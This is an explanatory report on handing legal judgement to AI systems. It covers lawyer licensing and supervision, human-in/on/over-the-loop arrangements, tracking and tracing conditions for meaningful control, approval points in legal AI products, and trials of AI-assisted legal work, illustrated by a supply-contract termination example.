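# Delegating Legal Judgement to AI: Control, Supervision and the Risks of a Fast Transition

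## Legal judgement, licensing and delegation before AI

Legal judgement is the work of deciding what the law requires, or what a client should do, when the answer is not mechanical. Lawyers exercise it when they advise, negotiate and argue, and judges when they decide cases. Both now give parts of this work to AI systems that can find legal sources, summarise documents, draft letters and recommend a course of action. Delegation means giving a task, and some of the choices within it, to another person or to an AI system while remaining answerable for it. Lawyers delegated long before AI, and they developed their habits of supervision (directing, monitoring and correcting the work) around human juniors. Whether those habits also work for AI systems depends on why they worked for human juniors.

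An ordinary legal matter shows what there is to delegate. A company that makes garden furniture buys steel frames from a single supplier under a three-year contract with fourteen months left. Five of the last eight deliveries were four to nineteen days late, and the company wants to end the contract. One clause lets either side terminate if the other commits a "material breach" and fails to fix it within 30 days of written notice. The company has never sent a notice. Its operations manager replied to two of the late deliveries with friendly emails saying the delay was no trouble. A rival supplier offers a lower price but cannot start for three months.

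Some of the work on this file is clerical. Someone has to pull the delivery notes, put the dates in a table, find the termination clause and type the supplier's registered address on a letter. A careful person with no legal training can do all of it, and another can check it.

Legal analysis begins with the words "material breach". A lawyer looks for authority, meaning the statutes and past rulings that bind or guide a court, on how late and how frequent late deliveries must be before they count as a material breach. The lawyer also asks whether the manager's emails gave up the right to complain, and whether the supplier can "put right" a delivery that has already arrived late. The result is often a probability, such as that the company could probably terminate after proper notice unless a court gave weight to the emails.

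The company needs legal judgement to decide how to act on that probability. It could serve notice now and risk the supplier cutting it off before the rival can start. It could use the threat of notice to win a discount, or wait for a sixth late delivery to build a clearer record of lateness. If it terminates without the right to do so, it becomes the party in breach and may owe the supplier the profit on the remaining fourteen months. A good adviser would also ask whether the company wants to leave because of the late deliveries or because of the rival's price. No statute settles any of this, and two competent lawyers could advise differently.

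In *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026), the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere draws the upper boundary more strictly. He regards following a rule, applying a standard or settling on the most defensible-looking conclusion as only "calculation". Judgement requires stepping back from the plausible answer, looking at the problem from other people's positions, staying uncertain long enough to test the first conclusion, and then owning a decision that may be wrong. Testing a first conclusion is a way of thinking, so one can examine whether a machine does it well. But owning a decision means being exposed to its consequences, and a machine is not exposed to them however well it reasons. If legal judgement requires ownership, AI cannot exercise it by definition, and no evidence about the quality of its work could matter. It is more useful to define judgement by the kind of decision and to ask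 separately who answers for it.

### Why states license lawyers

The furniture company will struggle to tell whether its lawyer is any good. If it terminates the contract and the supplier doesn't challenge it, the advice may have been sound, or the supplier may not have bothered to sue. *Legal services market study*, the Competition and Markets Authority's (2016) review of the market in England and Wales, found that individuals and small businesses often cannot judge the quality of legal work before they buy it, and sometimes cannot judge it afterwards either. They buy rarely, so they learn little from experience. Some unknowingly pay for too little service and others for more than they needed.

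Errors can also be irreversible. People tend to need a lawyer at critical moments, such as a custody dispute or a threat to a firm's main asset, and the Competition and Markets Authority noted that later redress may not undo the harm. Ordinary consumer law is a weak safeguard because a client who cannot recognise poor work will not sue over it. Licensing moves some of the checking to before the work begins, by requiring qualifications. It also requires insurance and gives clients a way to complain. Most of the individuals the Authority surveyed had assumed that their provider was regulated and had not checked.

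Licensing also benefits courts. In the English and American systems, a judge decides largely on what the two sides put forward. A judge with a full caseload cannot look up every authority or reread every document, and so relies on the lawyers to cite rulings that exist and describe them fairly. Lawyers have a reason to be honest because a court's complaint can put their licence at risk.

Four duties matter most here. Competence requires a lawyer to have, or acquire, the knowledge and skill that the matter needs. Confidentiality forbids the lawyer from revealing what the client has entrusted to them, with narrow exceptions. Independence requires advice that serves the client and the law, free from the lawyer's own interests and outside pressure. Candour forbids the lawyer from misleading the court, even when doing so would help the client.

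In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities to authorised persons, who are licensed to carry them out. These include speaking for a client in court and conducting litigation. *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, a practice note from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, describes the conduct of litigation as narrow, consisting of formal steps such as issuing, filing and serving court documents. Advice on whether to end a supply contract is not reserved, so anyone may sell it, though a solicitor who does so remains subject to the profession's rules. American states generally require a licence for much more, including advice on a person's legal position, which they treat as the practice of law.

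The English list of reserved activities has a weak rationale. LETR's *The changing regulatory landscape*, part of a review of legal education and training, reports the regulation scholar Stephen Mayson's view that the list is largely the product of historical accident and political settlement. The difficulty of judging quality and the risk of irreversible harm are good reasons for regulating legal work, but they do not explain why English law reserves some activities and not others, since a client can suffer as much from a badly judged termination as from a badly filed claim.

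### How lawyers delegated to people

In all but the smallest law firms, several people share the work on a matter. A partner, who co-owns the firm and manages the client relationship, takes the furniture company's instructions and decides what the firm needs to find out. An associate, a qualified lawyer on a salary, researches material breach and drafts a note of advice and a notice. A paralegal, who has some training but usually no licence, builds the table of delivery dates. The associate then checks a few entries in the table against the delivery notes. The partner reads the draft advice, asks why it leaves out the manager's emails, rewrites the paragraph on risk and signs the letter, taking responsibility for the work.

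Lawyers have long delegated work to people without a licence. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, an account of a 2026 Court of Appeal judgment, mentions cases from 1883 and 2003 that confirmed the practice of handing litigation work to managing clerks and other unqualified staff. The court accepted that there had been a "widespread, general and well-regulated practice of delegation" before the 2007 Act, as quoted in Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur*, and held that the Act was not intended to end it. An unlicensed paralegal may even carry out the formal steps of litigation if an authorised person keeps responsibility and supervises properly. The lack of a licence therefore does not by itself make AI a new kind of delegate.

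Delegation saves money only if the partner does not redo the work. In the furniture matter, the partner never opens most of the delivery notes and reads perhaps two of the nine rulings in the associate's note. The partner takes the rest on trust, which rests on the junior's training, the partner's ability to question the junior, and the prospect of discipline if the junior is careless or dishonest.

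Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, find the same foundations in management theory. They draw on Peter Drucker's account, in which a manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and limits beforehand, does not intervene during the work, and assesses the result afterwards. This presupposes a subordinate who has absorbed the organisation's purposes through training, professional life and conversation, and who therefore knows a great deal that nobody wrote down. An associate two years into the job, for example, knows that a particular partner never threatens a step the client will not take, and that a particular client panics at the word "litigation".

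A language model has learned from far more legal text than any associate will read, and a firm can add its own precedents and instructions. But Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, rather than just answering a single prompt) has no professional socialisation and no tacit knowledge of the organisation. They propose writing down in advance what a human junior would have picked up: the purposes of the task, the limits of authority, the considerations that matter and the events after which a person must step back in. They accept that nobody can write all of this down at the start, so the instructions need revision as people discover from the agent's work what is missing.

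Questioning also survives in a changed form. When a partner asks an associate why they ignored the emails, the answer shows how the associate reasoned, and the conversation changes how the associate handles the next file. A partner can ask an AI system the same question at any hour, as often as necessary, and will get a fluent answer. But that explanation is further output and may not describe what produced the original work. Baum and colleagues also note that there is no guarantee that conversation will shift the system's underlying dispositions.

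An AI system cannot be disciplined as legal staff can. An associate who invents a ruling may lose the right to practise, and a paralegal may lose the job and the reference. An AI system, Artigliere writes, takes no oath, owes no duty to client or court, and bears no reputational or disciplinary consequence. The prospect of punishment therefore falls entirely on the human who signs. A firm can stop using a tool after a failure and a developer can retrain it, but the threat of a sanction cannot make the tool check a citation beforehand, as it does an associate. A better designed penalty would not change this. Economists model delegation as a problem of diverging interests that incentives can align, whereas Baum and colleagues locate the risk with an AI agent in dispositions that differ or drift from what the person in charge laid down.

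### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe where that human stands in relation to a "loop". The term comes from control systems, in which a sensor reads the world, a controller decides, an actuator moves something, and the sensor reads again. *Humanwashing* (2026) identifies a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues as possibly one of the earliest to include a human operator in such a loop.

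*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who approves each decision, a human on the loop as someone who watches the system work and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop as someone who sets the aims and reviews results overall. On the furniture file, the partner is in the loop if she approves every letter before it goes out. She is on the loop if the system sends the supplier routine reminders while she monitors the correspondence and can stop the system. She is over the loop if she tells the system which suppliers to chase, forbids it to concede anything, and reads a report at the end of the month.

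*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. A system with a human in the loop produces no output until the human acts, while a system with a human on the loop produces its output unless the human intervenes. Suppose one system waits for a partner to approve a letter and another gives her an hour to object. The two may look nearly alike on screen, but if she is away for that hour, the first sends nothing and the second sends the letter. On this test, a lawyer whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if she approves the letter without reading it.

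A supervisor who checks actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across them. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. There is a good reason for each refusal, but over a week most of them fall on students, whom the head has a commitment to mentor. The furniture company could have a similar problem. An agent that manages its suppliers might grant a few days' grace each time a delivery is late, until the emails together suggest that the company never minded lateness. A person reviewing those emails one at a time would probably have approved them all.

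Usage of these terms varies. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, used "human-over-the-loop" in its 2020 AI governance framework for a supervisory role that overlaps with what others call "on the loop". *Humanwashing* objects that putting a human in, on or next to the loop leaves it largely unclear who controls what. A client whose firm promises "a human in the loop" knows that someone will take some action, but still needs to know what that person sees and has time to consider.

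### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to say what real control requires came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that a human's presence is not enough, since a person may have the power to act but lack the information or options to use it well. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

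Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. Their example is an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies but turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A legal tool that recommends termination whenever a file contains many late deliveries could likewise be right about the furniture company by accident. A lawyer can check for this by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the manager's emails from the file or adding that the company could not survive three months without frames. If neither the recommendation nor the reasoning changes, the tool is probably not tracking the relevant reasons and facts.

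The condition leaves open whose reasons count. Legal practice partly answers this, because a lawyer's duties limit what the client may ask. If the dispute reached court and the company wanted to withhold emails that the rules obliged it to disclose, a system that helped it do so would be tracking the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state explicitly that control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

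Tracing requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one human who understood it and could influence it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Their responsibility can arise from an earlier choice or duty. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and a pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a partner who arranges to approve two hundred AI-drafted letters a day is responsible for that arrangement, even if no one could have read the two-hundredth carefully.

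The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and this is the part of the condition a law firm can most easily fail. Suppose the engineers at a software company know that their tool skips long email attachments, but assume that lawyers will check for anything missing. The partner knows that she will answer for the letter to the supplier, but believes that the tool has read the whole file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap. Professional rules may still make the partner liable for the letter, but when it went out, nobody both knew of the flaw and thought it was their job to catch it.

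## How choices within a legal task pass from lawyer to AI

When a partner signs the letter to the furniture company's supplier, she takes responsibility for every choice behind it, including any she never knew about. The way the firm has arranged the work determines how many of those choices she made herself.

A lawyer using a drafting assistant makes one request at a time and reads each answer before making the next. With an agent that has set approval points, she describes the whole objective, and the agent carries out many steps but pauses at those points until she approves. In a workflow with only final sign-off, software takes the matter from the client's first message to a finished letter, which is the first thing she sees.

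### Seven choices behind one letter

The operations manager asks whether the company can get out of the contract, and someone has to turn that into a question a lawyer can research. Asking whether the late deliveries amount to a material breach leads to rulings on termination, while asking how the company can get frames on time and at a fair price for the next fourteen months leads to a negotiation. A lawyer with a drafting assistant chooses the question before typing anything. An agent writes its own version of the question into a plan, which the lawyer can change. In a sign-off-only workflow, the manager may choose the question unknowingly by picking "contract termination" on a request form.

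The next choice is which facts to consider. The delivery notes are obviously relevant, but the manager's two friendly email replies look relevant only to someone who has wondered whether the company gave up its right to complain. A lawyer using an AI assistant decides which documents to upload. An AI agent searches wherever the approved plan allows, so it finds the emails only if the plan covers the manager's mailbox. In a sign-off-only workflow, the AI starts with whatever the manager attached, and he may not think to include his own emails.

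Even when AI only assists a lawyer, it partly determines which authorities she relies on, because its search selects the rulings she sees. In a June 2026 Law Gazette feature by Joanna Goodman, Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that Legora, a widely used legal AI platform, does not have access to every source of legal information. By contrast, OpenAI's Astra for Law, a product for American lawyers, includes more than 99.9% of the published US rulings that bind later courts, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US*. A lawyer using it can be fairly sure that it contains the right ruling, but she still depends on the search to find it.

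Someone then has to weigh what the search found. Suppose one ruling treats a friendly reply to a late delivery as giving up the right to complain, and another treats it as mere politeness. A lawyer with an assistant can read both and decide which is closer to the manager's emails. An agent may make that choice itself and give her a paragraph based on it, and she will probably read the rulings only if she doubts the paragraph.

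A lawyer who uses an AI assistant works out the strategy with the client, deciding whether to serve notice, bargain for a discount or wait. An AI agent can set out these options and stop for her to pick one. If she only signs off on the finished work, she receives a draft notice, and the agent has already chosen that option over the others.

The table shows who typically makes each choice. A playbook is an organisation's written list of the positions it will accept on common points.

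| Choice | Drafting assistant | Agent with approval points | Final sign-off only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Lawyer | AI proposes a plan, lawyer edits it | Request form or AI |
| Selecting facts | Lawyer | AI, within the sources the lawyer approved | AI |
| Finding authority | AI searches, lawyer reads and searches again | AI | AI |
| Weighing authority | Lawyer | AI, unless it has to stop here | AI |
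| Choosing a strategy | Lawyer, with the client | Lawyer, from options the AI sets out | AI or the playbook |
| Drafting | AI, then lawyer | AI, then lawyer | AI, with any edits the lawyer makes |
| Deciding to send | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer |

The arrangements differ mainly in the five choices made before drafting. The last two rows barely change between them, so a client who asks only who wrote and who approved the letter will get much the same answer under each. Baum and Laux's test doesn't distinguish the arrangements either, because nothing leaves the firm until the lawyer acts, so she is always in the loop.

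A lawyer can also give away a choice that the arrangement leaves to her. *Legal AI Drafting & Agentic Work*, a page by the legal publisher LexisNexis about its Protégé software, includes a testimonial from a partner at a small firm who asked Protégé about an urgent matter. Protégé suggested which type of motion (a formal request to the court) to file and then drafted it, and the partner was delighted. LexisNexis states on the same page that lawyers remain responsible for strategy, as this partner no doubt was, but the idea of filing that type of motion came from the software.

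### Where current products stop for a lawyer

For most of the last decade, according to Harvey's *AI agents for legal work* (2026), lawyers used AI as a drafting assistant, highlighting a clause, asking a question and pasting the answer into a draft. Harvey, one of the largest legal AI companies, says this is ending, and that the agent now does the work while the lawyer decides what to keep. Harvey has a reason to say this because it sells agents, but its rivals' products have moved in the same direction.

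Several of these products have the user approve a plan. Protégé lists its planned steps, and the user edits and approves them, follows progress and reviews the result. Harvey's *Two types of legal work one agentic platform* describes a similar sequence for complex work, with the agent logging lower-stakes decisions as it goes. Harvey's *Long Horizon Agents*, a help page for a feature in early access, says lawyers can hand over a complex task and turn to other work while the agent checks in at key decision points.

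Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a legal version of its GPT-6 Astra model on 17 September. OpenAI applies a comparable rule to the general model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, if a user does not answer the model's question, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on important decisions.

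All of this depends on telling important decisions from minor ones before or during the work. Whether to search the operations manager's mailbox looks like a minor decision about search settings, which an agent could reasonably log before carrying on. But two emails in that mailbox may decide whether the company can terminate, and nobody can know that until somebody reads them. Better rules about which kinds of decision need approval would help only a little, because this decision's importance depends on what the search would have found.

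Other products leave the lawyer with little more than final sign-off. Wordsmith, which makes software for companies' in-house legal teams, gives the example of a standard non-disclosure agreement that arrives by email. The software compares it with the playbook, classes it as low-risk and marks up changes, and the lawyer clicks once to approve and send. Legora's Intake works inside Slack. According to LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026), an employee sends a request, and the agent chases missing information and prepares a first draft from the legal team's playbooks. A lawyer reviews the draft before anything goes back. Goodman describes a more elaborate product, the free platform Lavern, where a user can assemble a "firm" from 67 specialist agents. One interviews the user about the case, others debate the approach, and the resulting documents go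 through ten rounds of automated verification before a human reviews them.

Some requests never reach a lawyer. LawFuel reports that Harvey's Intake, launched within a day of Legora's, runs an approved agent and brings in a lawyer when review is needed. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a "front door" for colleagues' legal questions that answers routine ones straight away, using guidance the legal team has approved, and sends the rest to the right lawyer. Here the lawyers are over the loop, because they exercised their judgement when they approved the guidance and decided what counts as routine.

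Customers make many of these decisions when they set up the software. According to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, the company's 12 legal plugins, which package common tasks for its Claude models, each begin with a short interview about the team's playbook, its risk tolerance and who should receive escalated problems. The website AI Productivity reports that the plugins also have explicit gates before anything is filed or sent. Harvey's *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026) reports that customers had created more than 25,000 agents of their own on its platform by May 2026, compared with about 500 ready-made ones. Whoever in the firm builds an agent therefore often chooses where it stops for approval.

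Surveys show that lawyers' use of AI has spread fast, but not which arrangement they use. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* quotes a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) reported generative AI use within their teams, up from 44% a year earlier and 20% in 2023. A general counsel could truthfully report this if only one team member had tried it. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*, a weaker source, reports that 69% of 1,300 legal professionals personally use general-purpose AI for work. Neither figure distinguishes lawyers who ask AI for a synonym from those who approve contracts it has finished.

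### What a final reviewer cannot see

A partner who took the client's instructions herself knows about the manager's emails, so she can ask why an associate's advice leaves them out. If she first sees the matter in a finished letter, she can check every date and citation, find them all correct, and approve a notice without knowing about two emails that might defeat it. She can miss strategic options in the same way. If the advice compares only serving notice now with waiting for another late delivery, she will choose between those and may never consider the possible discount.

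In Goodman's feature, Alex Smith of the software company iManage says that a lawyer using AI on case law cannot tell what it has left out without going back to the originals. A human junior leaves things out too, but the partner was protected partly by accident, because she learned the facts while doing the early work on the matter. An arrangement that saves her that work also removes the knowledge she would have used in her review.

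A finished draft also anchors its reader, pulling later judgement towards itself. Someone handed a competent notice of breach checks it for mistakes, and often there are none. Had they started with only the client's problem, they would have asked what the company should do. David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka, also quoted by Goodman, thinks invented cases are the easier problem, since a cited rule either exists or it doesn't. He worries more about a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the matter at hand.

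Software can discourage anchoring. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed legal professionals about three experimental tools. One shows a writer up to fifty comparable sentences from earlier documents side by side and blocks copying and pasting. Its designers wanted academic writers to compare examples without fixing on one. Two of the lawyers objected that legal drafting usually starts from an old document and changes it as little as possible. The anchor is useful to them. It saves time and keeps tested wording, and a lawyer who knows the old document well also knows where it might not fit.

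A playbook settles what counts as acceptable even earlier, before the matter exists. Anthropic's contract checker marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and sends anything that needs sign-off to the right approver. Suppose the furniture company decides to switch to the rival supplier and runs the rival's contract through such a checker. The contract lets either side terminate for a material breach that the other fails to fix within 30 days of notice. The playbook lists this common clause as standard, so the reviewer focuses on other clauses. But this clause caused the company's original dispute, because it is hard to say how anyone "fixes" a delivery that has already come late. A lawyer who remembered that dispute would have asked for a right to terminate after, say, three late deliveries in six months.

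Harvey acknowledges this weakness in *Rebuilding playbook review as a multi agent system*, which says that a playbook alone cannot capture the nuance of a deal. For example, a reviewer would allow an important customer more leeway. Harvey says a good system recognises clauses where such context matters and passes them to a human with its reasoning. That works when the system has the relevant context, but the company's bad experience with its present supplier might be recorded in a different folder or known only to the operations manager.

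Playbooks are older than AI, and there is nothing wrong with exercising judgement once and applying it many times. A playbook that a senior lawyer wrote carefully may well produce better contracts than a tired associate working alone. But it matters who wrote the playbook and whether anyone can still change it. LexisNexis offers ready-made instructions for legal tasks, including one for generating playbooks, so a firm's standard of what is acceptable could begin as AI output, or as the work of experts at a company the firm does not control.

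### Tracking and tracing under each arrangement

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, which distinguish the arrangements better than whether a human is present. Tracking requires that the system respond to the right reasons and facts, and tracing requires that someone both understand the system and know they are accountable for it.

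With a drafting assistant, the lawyer does much of the tracking herself. If the company could not survive three months without frames, she knows this and asks the assistant for something else. Tracing the result to her is also fairly easy. Control is weakest in the search for legal authority, because she may not know what the collection lacks.

An agent with approval points satisfies tracking only to the extent that someone supplies the relevant reasons when it stops for approval, or the material it can search already contains them. The partner can test this on the plan before any work begins. If she adds that the rival supplier cannot start for three months and the plan stays the same, she has found a problem. As for tracing, she can answer for a plan that she read and edited, but she can answer in the same way for the logged decisions only if she reads the log and knows how the agent decides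 what to log and what to ask. The person who knows this may be an engineer at the vendor, or a colleague who built the agent and has since left.

Final sign-off can still meet the tracking condition, since a well-built workflow might respond to the manager's emails more reliably than an overworked associate would. The condition concerns how the system behaves, and a human who intervenes often can make that behaviour worse. But the system will probably track the general reasons that somebody wrote into the playbook, and it will respond to what a particular client wants this month only if someone has told it.

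Final sign-off does worst on tracing. The lawyer who approves the letter knows she is responsible for it but may understand little of how it was produced, while the people who understand the workflow may not see the letter as their responsibility. Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, compares such a lawyer to a fuse, which does not direct the current and exists to absorb the failure. He asks whether the named lawyer is really conducting the litigation if a system selects the next procedural step, generates the court documents and shapes the strategy with only nominal review. He is concerned with court work, where the answer has legal consequences, but the furniture company's partner could be in the same position with an ordinary letter.

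The arrangement alone does not determine whether a lawyer satisfies tracing. A partner who wrote the playbook, tested the workflow on twenty old files and still handles some matters by hand may satisfy it with a single click at the end, but a colleague who joined last month and clicks the same button probably does not.

### What lawyers say they would keep

Swoopes and colleagues interviewed 22 people from several countries and asked them directly which tasks they would not want AI to perform. The sessions lasted 60 to 75 minutes and included demonstrations of the three experimental tools. Participants averaged 16.5 years in the profession. At least eight had titles such as general counsel, attorney or associate, four were legal academics, and the rest included retirees and people in legal operations and advocacy. Twenty already used commercial AI assistants. Because the sample was small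 and recruited through professional networks, the proportions are weak evidence about lawyers in general, but the reasons participants gave are informative.

Most of the limits participants set applied to the end of a task. Four would not delegate final legal writing even if AI could produce a strong draft, citing the need for precise wording and their personal responsibility for it. Three insisted that a human review output before submission, and another thought it unprofessional to send a contract with unchecked edits. The other large group of limits concerned strategy and relationships. One participant regarded setting goals and making trade-offs for a particular client as core legal work that does not suit automation. Another would not automate building trust with clients, and a third considered even sharing correct findings with the other side a strategic act.

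Hardly any participants set a limit on AI use in the middle of a task. One did not want to rely on AI to read judicial opinions, because a summary can miss nuance and leave out an argument that a lawyer might have used. This participant preferred a tool that greys out less important words, because with an ordinary AI summary, "I don't know what got left out". The other limits fall roughly where the tools' makers have put approval points. That could mean that the makers have listened to lawyers, or that people find it easier to name the moments when they feel responsible than the steps where they would fail to notice someone else's choice.

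Three participants said they would not rule out delegating any task to AI, provided that a human set the context and oversaw the work. One saw using AI as an ethical obligation to clients, another pointed to EU rules that require human control, and the third expected better prompting to improve results.

"Subject to review" covers quite different habits, even among these three. Two use an AI summary as their first look at a document, though both also stressed how much a lawyer depends on the exact words of a text. The third picks out the difficult passages first, then has the AI read them and compares its reading with their own, avoiding whole-document summaries for fear of losing a critical detail. All three review the output, but only the third routinely starts with an independent view to compare it with. I expect that to matter more than whether a lawyer has a list of forbidden tasks.

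### Approval points and the steps between them

One argument for control at defined points is that a lawyer who reviews everything an agent does will save little time and soon stop reading carefully. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm*, which the legal software company Filevine wrote for the National Law Review in 2026, proposes deciding in advance what an agent may do. Its example is a building foreman told to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete cannot arrive until Monday, so he hires another crew at a 50% premium without asking. His instructions were sound, but nobody had limited his authority to spend.

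Filevine sorts tasks by risk. Agents may run freely on administrative work such as routing enquiries and organising documents. They may draft research memos and chronologies, but a lawyer must be able to click from each claim to its source. They may not act autonomously in final settlement negotiations or on a strategy that could end a case. A human must release every email to a client, an opponent or a court, and the firm keeps a log of the agent's reasoning on high-stakes tasks.

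This puts the lawyer's attention where mistakes are hardest to undo. An agent can redo a bad table of delivery dates, but if the furniture company wrongly tells its supplier that the contract is over, a second letter may not repair the damage.

An irreversible mistake often begins in a reversible step. Suppose an agent organises the furniture company's documents. Filevine would let it do this freely, on the ground that such work involves no legal judgement. The agent files the manager's friendly emails under "logistics" because they discuss delivery slots. A second agent then builds a chronology from the "contract dispute" folder, so the chronology omits the emails. The partner checks every entry against its source and finds them all accurate. She reads the notice, which matches the chronology, and releases it. Each safeguard has worked as designed, but none has brought the emails to her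 attention. Filevine gives a similar example of a serious failure, in which an agent misapplies a filter for confidential legal communications and leaves a key document out of the material that goes to the other side.

One of Swoopes and colleagues' participants thought always-on assistants were riskier than tools a lawyer opens deliberately, because the work could go off course without anyone noticing. Another thought it impossible to specify every necessary check in advance, which is a problem for any scheme of fixed approval points.

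Logs help less than they seem to. A log can show that the agent searched only the "contract dispute" folder, and a partner who already suspects a gap can use it to find the missing emails. But it will not list the strategies that the agent never generated. Reviewing a log of four hundred steps also takes the sustained attention that approval points were meant to spare the partner.

The release click is still worth keeping, since it takes seconds and stops errors like the foreman's. But the agent should also stop earlier, at the choices a reviewer cannot reconstruct from the finished letter. On the furniture file, it would stop after searching for facts and list the folders and mailboxes it did not open, then stop again before drafting and list the strategies it rejected and why. The partner could write down her own first view before reading either list. Swoopes and colleagues favour the same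 principle in software design, that users must be able to notice when AI has made a consequential choice and have enough context to judge it.

Extra review stops take time, and their value depends on what lawyers do at them. A firm could test this by recording how often its partners change a plan before approving it, and by occasionally leaving an important document out of a test file to see who asks for it. If partners approve nearly every plan unchanged and nobody notices the missing document, the early stop gives the firm little more control than the final approval.

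## How well AI does legal work, alone and with a lawyer

How much review a client should pay for depends on how good the AI's work would be without it. An hour of a partner's time is worth paying for if the letter to the furniture company's supplier would otherwise be poor, but if the letter is already better than the partner's own would be, her review could make it worse. The earliest experiments compared the work of law students who had an AI assistant with that of students who didn't. Later ones compare the AI's own work with a lawyer's, or with a list of what a good answer needs.

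### Law students with an AI assistant

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a large language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota watched about two hours of training videos, then completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's job, using OpenAI's GPT-4 on some and not on others. The graders did not know who had used AI.

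| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract between a homeowner and a house painter | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

Even the largest gain in quality was smaller than the usual gap between a B+ and an A−. Where GPT-4 improved quality, it helped the weakest students most, but it saved fast and slow students about the same amount of time. Before seeing any grades, the students correctly guessed which tasks it had helped with. In 2023, then, a law firm could expect AI to help it produce work of about the same quality in less time.

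The form of the help mattered too. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess. When AI highlighted the important passages, students finished about 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and adding the summary to the highlighting gave a smaller gain than highlighting alone. One lawyer interviewed by Swoopes and colleagues wanted software to grey out less important words rather than summarise, and these results suggest that approach may help others too.

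By late 2024 lawyers had two newer kinds of tool. A retrieval-based tool searches a collection of legal sources and passes what it finds to the model, so the model can base its answer on those sources. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool from vLex, and o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The two companies gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

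The 127 participants were upper-level students at the University of Minnesota and the University of Michigan. According to Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025), the researchers worked with practicing lawyers to develop six tasks, including an email to a client, a contract, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. Every student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, assigned at random.

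This time quality rose as well. According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), both tools substantially improved the work on four of the six tasks. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports that o1-preview improved quality by 10% to 28% and that the tools helped less with transactional work, such as contracts. The tools helped most with drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

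Schwarcz and colleagues also report that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives separate ranges of about 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Productivity here combines the quality of the work with the time it took, as the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* points out, so these figures don't measure time saved alone. If a student produces work that is 20% better in 30% less time, the ratio of quality to time rises by 71%, but a client who pays by the hour saves 30%.

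Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues infer that a tool combining retrieval with reasoning might do better than either tool, and most legal products now on sale combine the two.

Testing students instead of experienced lawyers could bias these results in either direction. GPT-4 helped weaker students most, so experienced lawyers might gain less from it. But they are also better able to notice its mistakes, so they might gain more. The tasks also leave out some of the work. For example, a student who is given a complaint to analyse doesn't have to decide what to analyse.

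### Practising lawyers with an AI assistant

A trial from October 2026 studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms rather than students. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave some of the lawyers a custom drafting assistant and followed them for three months. Independent attorneys then scored the drafts without knowing who had used it. Drafts by lawyers with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after ninety. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted draft at ninety days was better than about 65% of the unassisted ones.

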